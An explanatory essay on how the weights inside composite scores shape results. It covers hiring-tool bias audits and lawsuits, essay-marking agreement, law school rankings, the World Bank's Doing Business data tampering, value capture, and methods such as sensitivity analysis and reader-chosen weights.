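New York City requires a yearly independent bias audit of software that substantially assists or replaces hiring decisions. In Eightfold's version, the auditor finds the share of each group that scores above the overall median, then divides it by the highest group's share to get the impact ratio. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) covered millions of applications scored by Eightfold. Women had an impact ratio of 0.987 compared with men. White applicants had the lowest ratio of any racial group, at 0.881 compared with Black applicants. When the audit combined race and sex, the lowest ratio was 0.830, for white women compared with Black women. Eightfold passed the audit, which didn't test for differences by age or disability. The company has had its model audited again since, most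 recently in March 2026.

This is useful evidence against large differences by race and sex, but it doesn't show whether the weights make sense, because scores drawn at random would pass the same test almost perfectly.

Averages can also hide bias in particular jobs. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for warehouse jobs, and another 100 from each apply for finance jobs. The software recommends 60 from the first group and 40 from the second for the warehouse, and the reverse for finance. Each group gets 100 recommendations from 200 applications, so the overall impact ratio is a perfect 1, but within each job it is only 0.67. Sarah Bana of Chapman University told HRD that she and her colleagues found roughly this pattern (*Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*).

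The study examined 4 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022, all screened by one vendor's tool. According to eWeek's *Stanford Study*, the impact ratio was below 0.8 for Black applicants in about one in ten positions, and for Asian applicants in one in 20. The affected positions attracted many applications, so 26% of Black candidates had applied to one.

Stanford HAI reports that the researchers also found the tool shut some people out wherever they applied. Software's consistency, usually an advantage, makes this worse. If ten recruiters each reject 70% of applicants independently, an applicant has about a 3% chance of being rejected by all ten. If all ten rely on the same score for similar jobs, that chance could be as high as 70%.

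Eightfold also uses stricter tests. Its *Responsible AI* describes one that checks whether the model identifies "genuinely qualified" candidates equally often in each group. But someone first has to decide who is qualified. If they rely on past hiring decisions, a qualified person whom every employer overlooked counts as unqualified, and the test won't detect the mistake.

### Marking essays like the teachers

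Essay-marking software has a similar problem, because its makers usually judge it by how well it agrees with human graders. It can give an essay one overall mark or separate marks for traits such as argument and language. A common measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa:

*κ* = 1 − (average squared gap between the two sets of marks) / (average squared gap if the marks were paired at random)

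Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Squaring the gaps makes one disagreement of two marks count as much as four disagreements of one mark.

Suppose a rubric tells teachers to weight argument and language equally, but in practice they give language three quarters of the weight:

| Essay | Argument | Language | Mark with equal weights | Teachers' mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
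| 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A program that copies the teachers' scores exactly gets a kappa of 1, while one that follows the rubric gets 0.89. A school that picks the program that agrees more with the teachers will therefore choose the one that departs from the rubric. The student who wrote essay 1, perhaps in a second language, then gets a 2 instead of the 3 they would get under the rubric.

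The kappa of 0.89 looks like excellent agreement, even though the rubric-following program weights the traits differently from the teachers. This is because essays 3 and 4 are each equally good or bad on both traits, so they get the same mark under any weights. For essays 1 and 2 alone, the kappa between the rubric-following program and the teachers is zero. A test with many essays that are good or bad on all traits can therefore show high agreement between graders with different priorities.

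Separate marks for each trait would let students and teachers see where the two programs differ. To give a single grade, the school would still have to choose weights, but it could publish them. The trait marks would also need checking, because a good impression of one trait can raise the marks for others, as it does with ESG raters and LLM judges.

### Whether a hiring score is a consumer report

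Kistler and Bhaumik rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which also covers reports that employers use in hiring. If the Act applies to match scores, an employer would have to give applicants a separate notice and get their permission before obtaining a report. Before rejecting an applicant because of the report, the employer would have to provide a copy and allow time to dispute errors. Applicants could also ask Eightfold what information it held on them and where that information came from.

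The plaintiffs have to prove only that Eightfold made consumer reports without following the rules, not that the score was biased. National Law Review puts the damages at $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so a million such violations would cost at least $100 million.

Eightfold has several possible defences. National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) suggests that a court may find that the company doesn't assemble information to supply consumer reports. In 2015 a court dismissed a similar claim against LinkedIn over a tool that helped employers find people to ask about a candidate, though Mintz (2015) notes that the plaintiffs could try again with a better complaint. The cases are only partly comparable, because LinkedIn's tool didn't score anyone. Federal guidance from 2024 supported the Eightfold plaintiffs' reading of the law. The government has since withdrawn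 that guidance, but Fox Rothschild (2026) points out that the law itself hasn't changed.

The case has moved to federal court. It was at the pleading stage in late April, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). On 1 October, Mills's *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026) still described it as an open test.

Even a complete victory would give applicants little control over the weights. Kistler could have Eightfold's data corrected if it gave her 9 years of experience instead of 19, but she couldn't use that right to undo a point deducted for a career gap that the data correctly showed. The act's general right to see one's file excludes "risk scores or predictors", although the copy an employer must provide before a rejection might include the score. The act lets people learn the main factors behind a credit score but has no equivalent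 rule for hiring scores.

### Challenging a criterion as discriminatory

*Mobley v. Workday* deals more directly with how scores are weighted. Derek Mobley and other applicants say that Workday's screening tools disadvantage people because of their race, age or disability. The court has already held that Workday could count as an agent of the employers that use its software, so it can't avoid the case just by saying it isn't the employer.

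On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin let most of the disputed claims go ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she found California's discrimination law could apply even if the applicants live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools in California. She dismissed one plaintiff's new claim about discrimination against Asian Americans and struck out a theory about Workday's own hiring, because the plaintiffs didn't have permission to add them.

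In one surviving claim, Jill Hughes, who has asthma and is a cancer survivor, alleges that hiring software can screen people out using proxies for illness, such as medical leave or patterns that suggest treatment. Workday argued only that she wasn't allowed to add this theory, so the court hasn't decided whether it is legally sufficient, let alone true. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* notes that the June decision is not a final ruling on the merits.

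If the claim succeeds, a court could examine whether the needs of the job justify penalising a career gap, which would directly challenge a weight in the score. But this would work only for criteria that disadvantage a protected group. An applicant who loses points for having worked at KFC would have to show that the penalty affects, say, Black or older applicants more than others. Mills also reports a federal memo from June 2026 arguing that disparate-impact enforcement contradicts the main US law on job discrimination. Mobley and the others are suing privately, so their case doesn't depend on government enforcement.

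### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act has banned "social scoring" by companies as well as governments since 2 February 2025. The ban covers scores that rate people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the scores lead to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated context. For example, it would likely cover rejecting a bookkeeper because of a score based on her dating history. It would not normally cover an ordinary match score that compares a CV with a job description, even if the score's weights are strange.

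Such scores belong instead to the act's "high-risk" category, which includes AI that filters job applications, evaluates candidates, decides on admission to schools and universities or assesses what students have learned. Under the act, these rules start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest.

The rules require developers to check their training data for bias and to design their systems so that people can oversee them. Employers must tell applicants that they are using such a system. Under Article 86, someone who is significantly harmed by a decision based on the system's output can ask for an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The EU credit-scoring rulings similarly allow people to ask what lowered their score. An applicant might learn that a career gap counted against her,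 but Article 86 doesn't require the employer to justify how much it counted.

The act addresses weights in its rules on technical documentation. A developer must record the relevance of the system's different parameters and "what the system is designed to optimise for", which is close to the target variable. Regulators can demand this documentation, but the act gives applicants and students no right to see it.

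## How published scores come to be treated as facts

The methods for calculating the HDI, the Intelligence Index and SCHUFA's new score are mostly public, so a determined reader could find many of the choices behind these numbers. But few people look, so a score can become an accepted fact about a country, a school or a person even when its formula is published.

### From qualities to quantities

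In 1998 the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens described the first part of this change, which they called commensuration. Commensuration expresses different qualities as amounts of one quantity, as prices and composite scores do. For example, one law school may train corporate lawyers while another trains people to defend tenants. A composite score describes both schools by a number of points, such as 71 for one and 64 for the other.

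Putting different things on a single scale, or commensuration, saves a lot of effort, since anyone can compare 200 law schools without visiting one. It also makes it harder to object that the things don't belong on the same scale. Espeland studied a proposed federal dam in Arizona that would have flooded much of a Yavapai reservation. The planners were willing to count the land as a cost, even a high one, but the Yavapai objected to pricing it at all, an objection that can't be entered as a figure in a cost-benefit table.

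### Why officials like numbers

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials turn to numbers, even poor ones, mainly when they lack outsiders' trust. In *Culture of Objectivity* (1996), he adds that close-knit groups can rely on private and unwritten knowledge, while "public, explicit, and impersonal" reasoning suits a large audience of strangers. British actuaries in the 19th century had enough standing to resist outside pressure to spell out their criteria, but American accountants in the 20th century gave in to similar pressure.

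When an official relies on a calculation, the decision no longer seems to be the official's own. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen sums up the appeal as being able to say, "It's not me, it's just the numbers." *Objectivity Laundering*, an excerpt from his 2026 book *The Score*, repeats one of Porter's examples, a 1948 cost-benefit analysis for the US national parks that valued each visitor's day at 12.5 cents. Analysts could estimate the profits of local businesses fairly objectively, but somebody had simply chosen the value of a visitor's day. A figure of 25 cents would have been no less correct, and it would have doubled that part of the benefits.

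The discount rate, the yearly percentage by which an analysis marks down future benefits, also depends on a value judgment. Suppose that spending $1,000 now brings in $1,100 next year. At a rate of 5%, that return is worth about $1,048 today, so the project passes. At 20%, it is worth about $917, so the project fails. (Nguyen gives $880, because he subtracts 20% instead of dividing by 1.2.)

If Porter is right, officials sometimes choose numbers because numbers hide judgment. An official who printed "we decided that a day in the mountains is worth 12.5 cents" above the total would lose some of the protection the calculation offered.

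### How the method gets lost

After a score is published, people usually lose sight of the choices behind it in three steps. First, they pass on the number without the notes that explain it. Nguyen (2024) argues in *The Limits of Data* that numbers are easy to share because their makers have removed whatever a stranger wouldn't understand. The historian Theodore Porter gives the example of land. People in England once measured it in hides, each enough to support an average family. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, so only locals could say how much land it was. A distant official can add up acres without knowing the soil, but the total doesn't show how many families the land can feed.

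Warnings about a score get lost in the same way. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) retells the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry's account of the Human Development Index. The committee that produced the index published a long report with the ranking and stated clearly that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and tried to improve their ranks.

Second, users compare ranks, which contain even less information than scores. If three countries score 71.3, 71.2 and 60, their ranks are evenly spaced, although the first two scores are nearly equal. Even if every country's score improves in the same year, some can still fall in rank. The makers of an index can't easily prevent people from using ranks. For example, people rank countries by the IMF's AI preparedness index even though the IMF advises against it.

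Third, other organisations build the score into their own rules and contracts. A university can automatically discard applications with a grade average below a cut-off. David Cameron, Narendra Modi and Vladimir Putin all based national targets on the World Bank's Doing Business ranking, according to Clinical Trials Arena, and the Bank made some loans conditional on a better rank. A country can then lose a loan because the formula changed, so the people who rely on the score have a practical reason to keep the formula as it is.

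### What a ranking did to American law schools

The magazine US News & World Report has ranked American law schools every year since 1990. Espeland and another sociologist, Michael Sauder, studied the rankings' effects in *Engines of Anxiety* (2016). The book draws on observation and more than 200 interviews with law students, deans and other administrators, according to its publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation.

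Law schools used to have different missions, such as academic research, corporate law or serving a poor local community. The ranking formula gave no credit for most of these, so a school that stuck to such a mission usually fell in the rankings, and then lost donations and applicants. Espeland and Sauder report that most schools gave up their missions and focused on what the formula counted, especially the grades and admission test scores of new students and the employment rate of graduates.

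Some of the changes had little to do with education. Schools moved scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high test scores. Some put applicants with low scores into part-time programmes, which the ranking left out at the time. Others gave unemployed graduates temporary jobs so that they would count as employed. Schools also sent brochures to deans at other schools, whose opinions were part of the formula.

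These reactions made the ranking look more accurate. Suppose that two schools are equally good, but a small difference in the data puts one 30th and the other 36th:

1. Applicants with high test scores choose the school in 30th place, so its average score rises and the other's falls.
2. Employers who recruit by rank hire more of its graduates.
3. Deans and lawyers who know little about either school remember the ranks when US News asks for their opinions.

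A few years later, the first school is ahead on test scores, jobs and reputation. Anyone who checks the old ranking against these figures will conclude that it was right all along, even though neither school's teaching may have improved. In admissions data from 1996 to 2003, ranks significantly affected students' decisions, which supports the first step.

Espeland and Sauder's interviews are good evidence of how deans and students explained their choices, but they can't show how much of the change the magazine's ranking caused. Schools cared about prestige before 1990, and Yale and Harvard were already famous.

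In November 2022, Yale Law School announced that it would stop giving US News its data, partly because the ranking discouraged schools from supporting public-interest careers and giving aid to students in need. Harvard's law school followed the same day, and dozens of others did later. US News kept ranking them, using data that schools must make public. It also changed its formula, cutting the weight of opinion surveys from 40% to 25% and raising the weight of employment ten months after graduation from 14% to 33%. In the next ranking, Yale tied for first with Stanford.

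The withdrawals therefore changed the weights but didn't end the ranking. A school can refuse to fill in the questionnaire, but it can't stop applicants and employers from reading the result. The new weights may be better for students, who presumably care more about finding a job than about deans' opinions. But one weight more than doubled from one edition to the next, which suggests that the weights reflect a judgment about what matters rather than a fact about law schools.

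### The World Bank's Doing Business ranking

The World Bank began publishing *Doing Business* in 2003, and the report came to rank 190 countries on how easy their rules made it to run a company. A country scored well if starting a business, getting a permit or registering property took few steps, little time and little money. It also gained points for lower business taxes, down to a threshold, but none for the roads or schools that the taxes paid for. An early version rewarded weak employment protection, until unions objected and the Bank removed that indicator from the ranking.

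The World Bank's *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement* (2020) described the *Doing Business* report as a tool for countries "seeking to measure costs of doing business". On that reading, the report was not wrong to leave out the benefits of regulation. But a minister who promised to climb the ranking was promising to treat the costs of doing business as what mattered. *A Landmark Victory* (2021), by the campaign group Oakland Institute, argues that the ranking pushed governments to dismantle labour rights and environmental safeguards. According to Devex's *Data concerns reopen debate over World Bank Doing Business rankings*, defenders replied that the ranking was only a snapshot of regulations and was never meant as a complete guide to policy.

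In June 2020 people inside the Bank reported that someone had improperly changed data in two editions. An internal review that December corrected them, as BloombergQuint's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* reported:

| Country and edition | As published | As corrected |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | 78th | 85th |
| Saudi Arabia, 2020 | most improved economy | no longer the most improved |
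| Azerbaijan, 2020 | not among the ten most improved | among the ten most improved |
| United Arab Emirates, 2020 | 16th | 16th, with a slightly lower score |

The Bank then hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reported its findings in September 2021 (Machen, Jones and colleagues, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*). The lawyers described how, days before the Bank published its rankings, people tried to raise China's rank by adding Hong Kong's data. When that failed, staff changed China's figures for starting a business, legal rights in getting credit and paying taxes (Niepelt, *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*). The investigators concluded that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, and the office of its president, Jim Yong Kim, had pressured staff. Georgieva, who by then headed the IMF, said she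 disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her. The IMF's board reviewed the matter and decided that the evidence did not conclusively show she had acted improperly.

In the 2020 edition of the World Bank's Doing Business report, managers told the team to raise Saudi Arabia's score after Jordan had come out ahead, according to Verdict. Azerbaijan did worse because Simeon Djankov, a senior official who had helped to create the index, overruled the team and left out three of the country's reforms, according to Norvan Reports' *World Bank Group to discontinue ‘Doing Business’ report*.

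The World Bank (2021) ended *Doing Business* on 16 September 2021, but some news coverage still repeated the old description of the report. The Anchor's *World Bank discontinues ease of doing business reports after ethics review* stated that *Doing Business* "provides objective measures of business regulations", just before describing how officials had altered those measures.

### Tampering and open choices

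Auditors could correct China's rank to 85th by applying the index's own rules. Those rules also set how many points a country earned for low taxes, and an audit could not determine whether that number was right. Anyone could inspect the choice in the published method, and people who accepted every figure in the report could still disagree about it.

Changes of method made openly can move a country's rank further than tampering did. Chile's rank ranged from 25th to 57th over about a decade, and tended to fall under its centre-left president and rise under her conservative rival. In 2018 Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa of the Center for Global Development, a think tank, recalculated the ranks using the same method for every year and found that most of this movement disappeared. The Bank had announced its changes of method, and a later review found no sign that anyone had aimed them at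 Chile. But a Chilean voter who saw the rank fall would naturally have blamed the government.

In 2013 an independent panel advised the World Bank to drop the overall ranks from its Doing Business index, but the Bank kept them. A second panel reviewed the index's method separately from the tampering. Its findings, published in the World Bank's *Report on External Panel Review of Doing Business Methodology* (2021), came out four days after the index ended.

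Business Ready, the World Bank's successor to Doing Business, appeared in October 2024, and its first edition covered 50 economies. It gives each economy separate scores for its regulations, its public services and how efficiently things work in practice, with no overall ranking. The Bank now surveys companies as well as experts, and it gives points for rules that benefit workers, consumers or the environment as well as rules that suit companies. These value judgments differ from those in Doing Business, and the Bank states them more openly. But each of the three scores is still a composite, and any journalist can average them and publish a ranking.

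### Value capture

Some students in Espeland and Sauder's study chose a highly ranked school because employers care about ranks. Most, however, seemed to care about the rank itself. Nguyen calls this value capture, which happens when three conditions hold:

- A person or group has rich or subtle values, or is still working them out.
- Their surroundings offer a simplified version of those values, often as a number.
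- They adopt that version unchanged, and it comes to dominate their decisions in that part of life.

His own example is a couple who went on holiday in Europe with friends and skipped the opera because it would not add enough to their Fitbit step counts. They had probably never decided that walking mattered more than art or friendship.

The definition of value capture excludes many cases in which people act on a score. Someone who wants to work on immigration reform may check law school rankings because a well-known school would give her influence, and then pick a lower-ranked school that teaches activism. She is using the number for her own purposes. A customer who stays with his bank to protect his SCHUFA score, and resents it, is responding to an incentive. Value capture can also be partial. An academic may still say that she cares about truth while judging each of her papers by its citation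 count.

Nguyen accepts that people get most of their values from family, friends and culture. He objects when people can't adjust the values they take over, as they normally do. When he began rock climbing, he tried to advance up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He began to enjoy it after he switched to looking for elegant climbs and doing them with control. Nobody can adjust a Fitbit's step count or the US News formula like this, because a measure that each person altered would no longer let strangers compare results. Choosing a better metric therefore doesn't remove the problem.

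Even when people help to design a metric, it can crowd out values that are harder to measure. Nguyen describes a slightly fictionalised campaign to defend the humanities at his university. The staff agreed on two targets, 5% more posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. He also wanted more creative work and a wider range of intellectual interests, but nobody could track those over the years, so they dropped out. He calls this value swamping.

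*The Score* also explains why people don't notice these value judgments. A score looks objective, so there seems to be nothing to decide, and it is so clear that there seems to be nothing more to learn. One of Nguyen's students asked what was wrong with measuring fitness by weight loss, since it was perfectly objective. Scales do measure weight objectively, but someone first has to decide that weight should stand for health. A whole industry can make the same mistake. Professional tasters score wine without food to keep conditions equal, and many winemakers now produce big, fruity wines that score well but go less well with dinner.

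The evidence for value capture is weaker than the evidence that people respond to incentives, because the two are often hard to tell apart by watching what people do. A student may pick the top-ranked school because she loves the rank or because she expects it to get her a job, and her choice is the same either way. Nguyen considers the HDI a clear case because a better rank brought no concrete reward, but good publicity is also a kind of reward for governments. In *优绩主义者为什么不快乐？*, a review of Nguyen's book, Yu (2026) objects that high achievers may simply want to score, and that blaming the rules of the game lets them avoid admitting it. Nguyen suggests choosing deliberately which scores to live by, but on how to stop playing other people's games, he admits, "I don't have a great answer here" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *Book Review*).

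### What shared numbers protect

Nguyen gives one of the best arguments for the law school ranking. In On the Media's *The Danger of Keeping Score*, he recalls that applicants used to rely on a guidebook of schools' own mission statements, which many people knew to be public relations. Applicants from families full of lawyers could ask around, but Nguyen, an immigrants' child, had no such connections. *Value Capture* describes the years before the ranking more favorably, with students choosing a school through careful reflection. Both accounts may be true, because the students who lost a rich process of deliberation were probably not the ones who gained access to information.

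Numbers can also limit favouritism. In Triple Canopy's interview *The Greatest Number*, Porter warns that a system based on discretion is especially bad for people whom others see as different, and that this can happen without any ill will. He would still let professional judgement temper the rules. An applicant who misses a published cut-off can check the arithmetic, while one rejected on a committee's general impression has little to challenge.

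A shared measure also makes failure visible. Citizens who know that registering a company takes 60 days in their country and five in a neighboring one can ask their government why. Nguyen accepts that some aims, such as cutting carbon emissions or vaccinating more people, need one clear target that everybody understands, and that such a target is worth the loss of detail. He sees much less to gain from a common standard for fitness, music or family life. He proposes setting some values for very large groups, some for communities and some for individuals, an approach he calls value federalism.

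To favour China in *Doing Business*, World Bank officials had to change particular figures, and staff could report those changes and auditors could reverse them. If the Bank had published only its general impression of each country, a favour to China might have left no trace. But the altered edition came out in October 2017, and nobody reported the changes internally until June 2020. In the meantime, readers who saw China in 78th place could not tell that anything was wrong.

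## Ways to expose or avoid hidden weights

SCHUFA's table of points and the EU's disclosure rules for ESG ratings let people look up some of the weights, but not see how different weights would change the ranking. A rater can show this by recalculating the ranking with other weights. It can also let other people set the weights, or decline to rank two options when their order depends on the weights.

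### Recalculating the ranking

Sensitivity analysis recomputes a score under other defensible choices. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) demonstrates it on the Technology Achievement Index of 2001, which rates countries on eight indicators such as patents, internet use and university enrolment. The procedure has four steps:

1. List the choices that the makers could reasonably have made differently. In this case, they were how to normalise, whether to drop an indicator, how to combine the indicators, how to set the weights, and which of 20 experts to ask.
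2. Pick one option for each choice at random and calculate the ranking.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. For each country, report the range that contains the middle 90% of its ranks.

Across 23 countries, recalculated ranks differed from published ones by an average of almost three places. The leaders stayed well ahead of the countries at the bottom, but ranks in the middle were much less stable. The Netherlands, published in 6th place, ranked anywhere from about 6th to 16th, depending on how the indicators were weighted and combined. The handbook concludes that if experts really disagree this much about how to build the index, the index is not a robust measure of technological achievement.

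The same runs show which choices matter most. For each option, the analyst averages the results of all the runs that used it, then checks how far those averages differ:

share of variation due to a choice = variance of its options' averages / total variance

| Choice | Share on its own | Share including combinations with other choices |
|---|---|---|
| How to combine the indicators | 25% | 43% |
| Which indicator to drop, if any | 15% | 44% |
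| Which expert's weights to use | 7% | 40% |
| How to set the weights | 4% | 33% |
| How to normalise | 0% | 1% |

The first column adds up to only 50%, so half of the variation comes from combinations of choices. An analyst who changed one thing at a time would miss it. (The second column adds up to more than 100% because each combination counts towards every choice involved.)

In a second test, the handbook's analysts assumed everyone had agreed on a weighted average, and the ranks became much more stable. But accepting a weighted average means accepting the value judgment that a country can make up for weak schooling with strong exports. Whoever runs a sensitivity analysis decides which value judgments to vary and which to hold fixed.

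### Ranges for 135 countries

Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI*, rank 135 countries on how well they govern AI from a human rights perspective. Government policy counts for 60% of the score, the involvement of civil society for 10%, and "enabling conditions" such as the rule of law for 30%. Before publication, an independent pre-audit recalculated the ranking in 47 ways. These are some of the ranges that Adeleke and colleagues published:

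| Country | Rank | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 6–11 |
| United States | 27 | 21–33 |
| China | 42 | 40–72 |
| Ukraine | 44 | 26–49 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48–79 |

China's and South Africa's ranges of possible ranks overlap, but a reader who saw only the published ranks would conclude that China is well ahead. China's published rank is near the best in its range, while South Africa's is near the worst. One likely reason is the weight on civil society, which would rise from 10% to a third if the three headings counted equally.

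These ranges are still too narrow. They come from 15 versions of the index (five ways of normalising combined with three sets of weights) and leave out each country's best and worst result. All 15 use a weighted average. Geometric means moved the ranks more than any other choice, but Adeleke and colleagues excluded them from the ranges because, in the index itself, a high score on one measure can offset a low score on another.

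Even the geometric means in the pre-audit penalized low scores only mildly. Many countries score zero under at least one heading, so the auditors added 50 to each heading's score before multiplying and subtracted 50 at the end. A country that scores 80 for policy, 0 for civil society and 40 for enabling conditions gets 60 with the index's weighted average, 0 with an ordinary geometric mean and about 56 with the adjusted one.

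The pre-audit also found that the indicator for fairness and non-discrimination was somewhat redundant, because its correlation with its group of indicators was 0.93. A lower weight for fairness and a higher one for environmental impact would have balanced the group better. The team kept equal weights "for parsimony and communications purposes", a reason few readers would have guessed from the formula.

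Some sensitivity tests are too coarse to be of much use. Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026), in *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, score laws against misinformation by the powers they give the state. Ordering corrections adds 1 point, removing content 2, fines 3 and imprisonment 5. When they gave every power the same weight, the regions with the highest and lowest average scores stayed the same. But a law that allows only imprisonment scores 5 under the original weights, compared with 3 for a law that allows corrections and removals, while under equal weights it scores 1 compared with 2. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that scores for individual countries may change, and warn against treating the index as a precise ranking.

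### Letting readers set the weights

The OECD's Better Life Index lets visitors to its website set the weights. They rate the importance of 11 aspects of life, such as health, income and housing, from 0 to 5, and the site ranks countries accordingly. It draws each country as a flower with 11 petals. A petal's length shows how well the country does on that aspect, and its width shows how much weight the visitor gave it, so the chart shows the visitor's value judgments along with the results.

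In *What matters the most to people?*, Balestra, Boarini and Tosetto (2018) analysed about 130,000 sets of weights that visitors had shared since 2011. Health, life satisfaction and education got the most weight. Men gave more weight to income than women did, and older people gave more to health and safety than younger ones.

These visitors were not representative of the public. Only 41% were women, 57% were between 15 and 34, and Balestra and colleagues assume that most were highly educated. The site couldn't detect whether someone had submitted several sets of weights. It had received more than eight million visits, about 60 for every set shared.

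In 27,242 responses from 2014, sex, age, region and national living conditions together explained only 1% to 2% of the variation in any of the weights people chose. Careless clicking may account for some of the remaining variation. Still, a separate index for women or pensioners would probably not fit most women or pensioners much better than a general one.

The rating scale also limits what visitors can express. The site divides each rating by the total, so someone who rates health 5 and the other ten aspects 4 gives health a weight of 5/45, or 11.1%, compared with 9.1% if all the ratings were equal. Health can get at most 5/15, or 33%, unless the visitor drops another aspect. Balestra and colleagues note that visitors never face a direct trade-off and may not realise that their ratings are relative.

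Small differences in ratings may therefore hardly move the ranking. Suppose one country is 2 points ahead of another on health and half a point behind on everything else:

| Rating for health | Rating for the other ten aspects | First country's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | −0.27 |
| 5 | 4 | −0.22 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.33 |

Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool also lets users change the weights, but it comes with a default set. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with 42 indicators for 36 countries and default weights that a panel of experts helped to choose. The tool's makers seem to have been more cautious at first. A page called *Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, on a website of personal notes, has what appears to be an earlier description, which warns that a single ranking can be "highly subjective or skewed" and leaves the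 settings to the reader.

Scores based on default weights are easy to quote. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* gives scores of 78.60 for the United States, 36.95 for China and 21.59 for India, all of which depend on one particular set of weights.

Users also can't add what the makers left out. The tool measures responsible AI by the number of conference papers about it, which Fattorini and colleagues acknowledge doesn't capture what companies do. They gave the heading a low weight because they had so little data. Someone who cares a lot about responsible AI can raise that weight, but this only makes conference papers count for more.

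### Asking a group

A rater can instead ask a chosen group of people to set the weights. In budget allocation, each member divides 100 points among the indicators, and the rater averages the results. In the analytic hierarchy process, members compare two indicators at a time and say how many times more important one is than the other, on a scale from 1 to 9.

In an example from the OECD handbook, patents are twice as important as royalties, royalties are twice as important as internet use, and patents are three times as important as internet use. The first two answers imply that the last one should be four. With three indicators, the method finds a compromise by multiplying each indicator's answers and taking the cube root:

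- patents: ∛(1 × 2 × 3) = 1.82, or 54% of the total
- royalties: ∛(½ × 1 × 2) = 1.00, or 30%
- internet use: ∛(⅓ × ½ × 1) = 0.55, or 16%

Paired questions bring such contradictions to light, which a budget can't do. But they take longer, since eight indicators make 28 pairs.

The two methods also give different weights. For the Technology Achievement Index, university enrolment got 18% from budget allocation and 25% from paired questions, while telephones got 10% and 5%. South Korea ranked 4th with the budget allocation weights and 2nd with the paired-question weights, while the Netherlands ranked 8th and 11th. The form of the question may partly explain the difference. People can easily say that one thing is five times as important as another without noticing how few points that leaves for the other, whereas dividing a budget of points makes this obvious.

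In both methods, people judge importance in the abstract, but a weight has no definite meaning until they know the scale. Conjoint analysis avoids this problem by having people choose between complete descriptions. For example, they might choose between a country with 80% of households online and 8 years of schooling and one with 62% and 11 years. Someone who can't decide between them is treating a year of schooling as worth 6 percentage points of households online. Researchers need many such choices from many people, and how they frame the questions can affect the answers.

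Asking more questions doesn't always produce better weights. When Pan and colleagues predicted the MultiPref raters' choices from at most one earlier choice each, 5 of 61 predictions were wrong. With up to eight earlier choices, 16 of 95 were wrong, and for four of the 80 raters, no set of weights fitted their choices. These numbers are small, but they suggest that some people don't apply one fixed set of weights.

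It also matters who sets the weights. For the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, the project's core team divided 100 points among the headings based on both how relevant each heading was and how reliable its data were. A low weight could therefore mean either that a heading mattered little or that the team couldn't measure it well. The OECD handbook recommends that experts set detailed weights, but says ordinary voters should decide how much economic, social and environmental questions count relative to each other.

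Voters disagree too. Balestra and colleagues describe a survey in which readers of three Italian newspapers divided 100 points among 11 aspects of well-being. Health came first, and people's politics and education mainly influenced how they divided the points. A citizens' panel, whose members are chosen by lot and hear evidence before they answer, would avoid relying on whoever happens to visit a website, but it would still need one of these methods to turn opinions into weights.

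Averaging a panel's weights can hide disagreement among its members. If half the panel gives health 90 points and income 10, and the other half does the reverse, the average is 50 points for each, which nobody proposed. The handbook's sensitivity analysis avoided this by using a single expert's weights in each run.

Another approach gives each country whichever weights make it look best, within limits. On the Technology Achievement Index, this moves Norway from 12th to 5th, and Finland, Sweden and the United States all get the top score. No government can complain that the weights are unfair to it. But the countries are no longer judged by the same weights, and each one's weaknesses count for less.

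### Leaving some pairs unranked

A rater can also rank two options only when the order doesn't depend on the weights. Suppose a tester adds three AI models to the A and B of the earlier example:

| Model | Coding | Honesty | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| B | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| C | 75 | 55 | 65 |
| D | 55 | 70 | 62.5 |
| E | 70 | 50 | 60 |

One model is better than the other on both tests in only four of the ten pairs. A is better than C and E, C is better than E, and B is better than D. The order of the other six pairs depends on the weights, even though the averages look like a clear ranking from first to fifth.

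If the tester declares that coding should count for between 40% and 60%, A also beats D and B also beats E under every permitted weighting, which leaves four pairs unranked. With a range of 45% to 55%, all ten pairs have a winner. Each narrower range ranks more pairs but requires a more specific value judgment.

Dominance becomes rarer as the number of criteria grows. If *k* criteria were unrelated and no options tied, one option would dominate the other in (½)^(*k* − 1) of pairs. With two criteria, that is half of all pairs. With four it is an eighth, and with nine it is one in 256.

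In the HUMAINE data, which cover four criteria, Pan and colleagues found that one AI model dominated the other in 78% of 30,425 comparisons. This was partly due to ties, but people who preferred a model on one criterion also tended to prefer it on the others, perhaps because a general impression influenced all four ratings.

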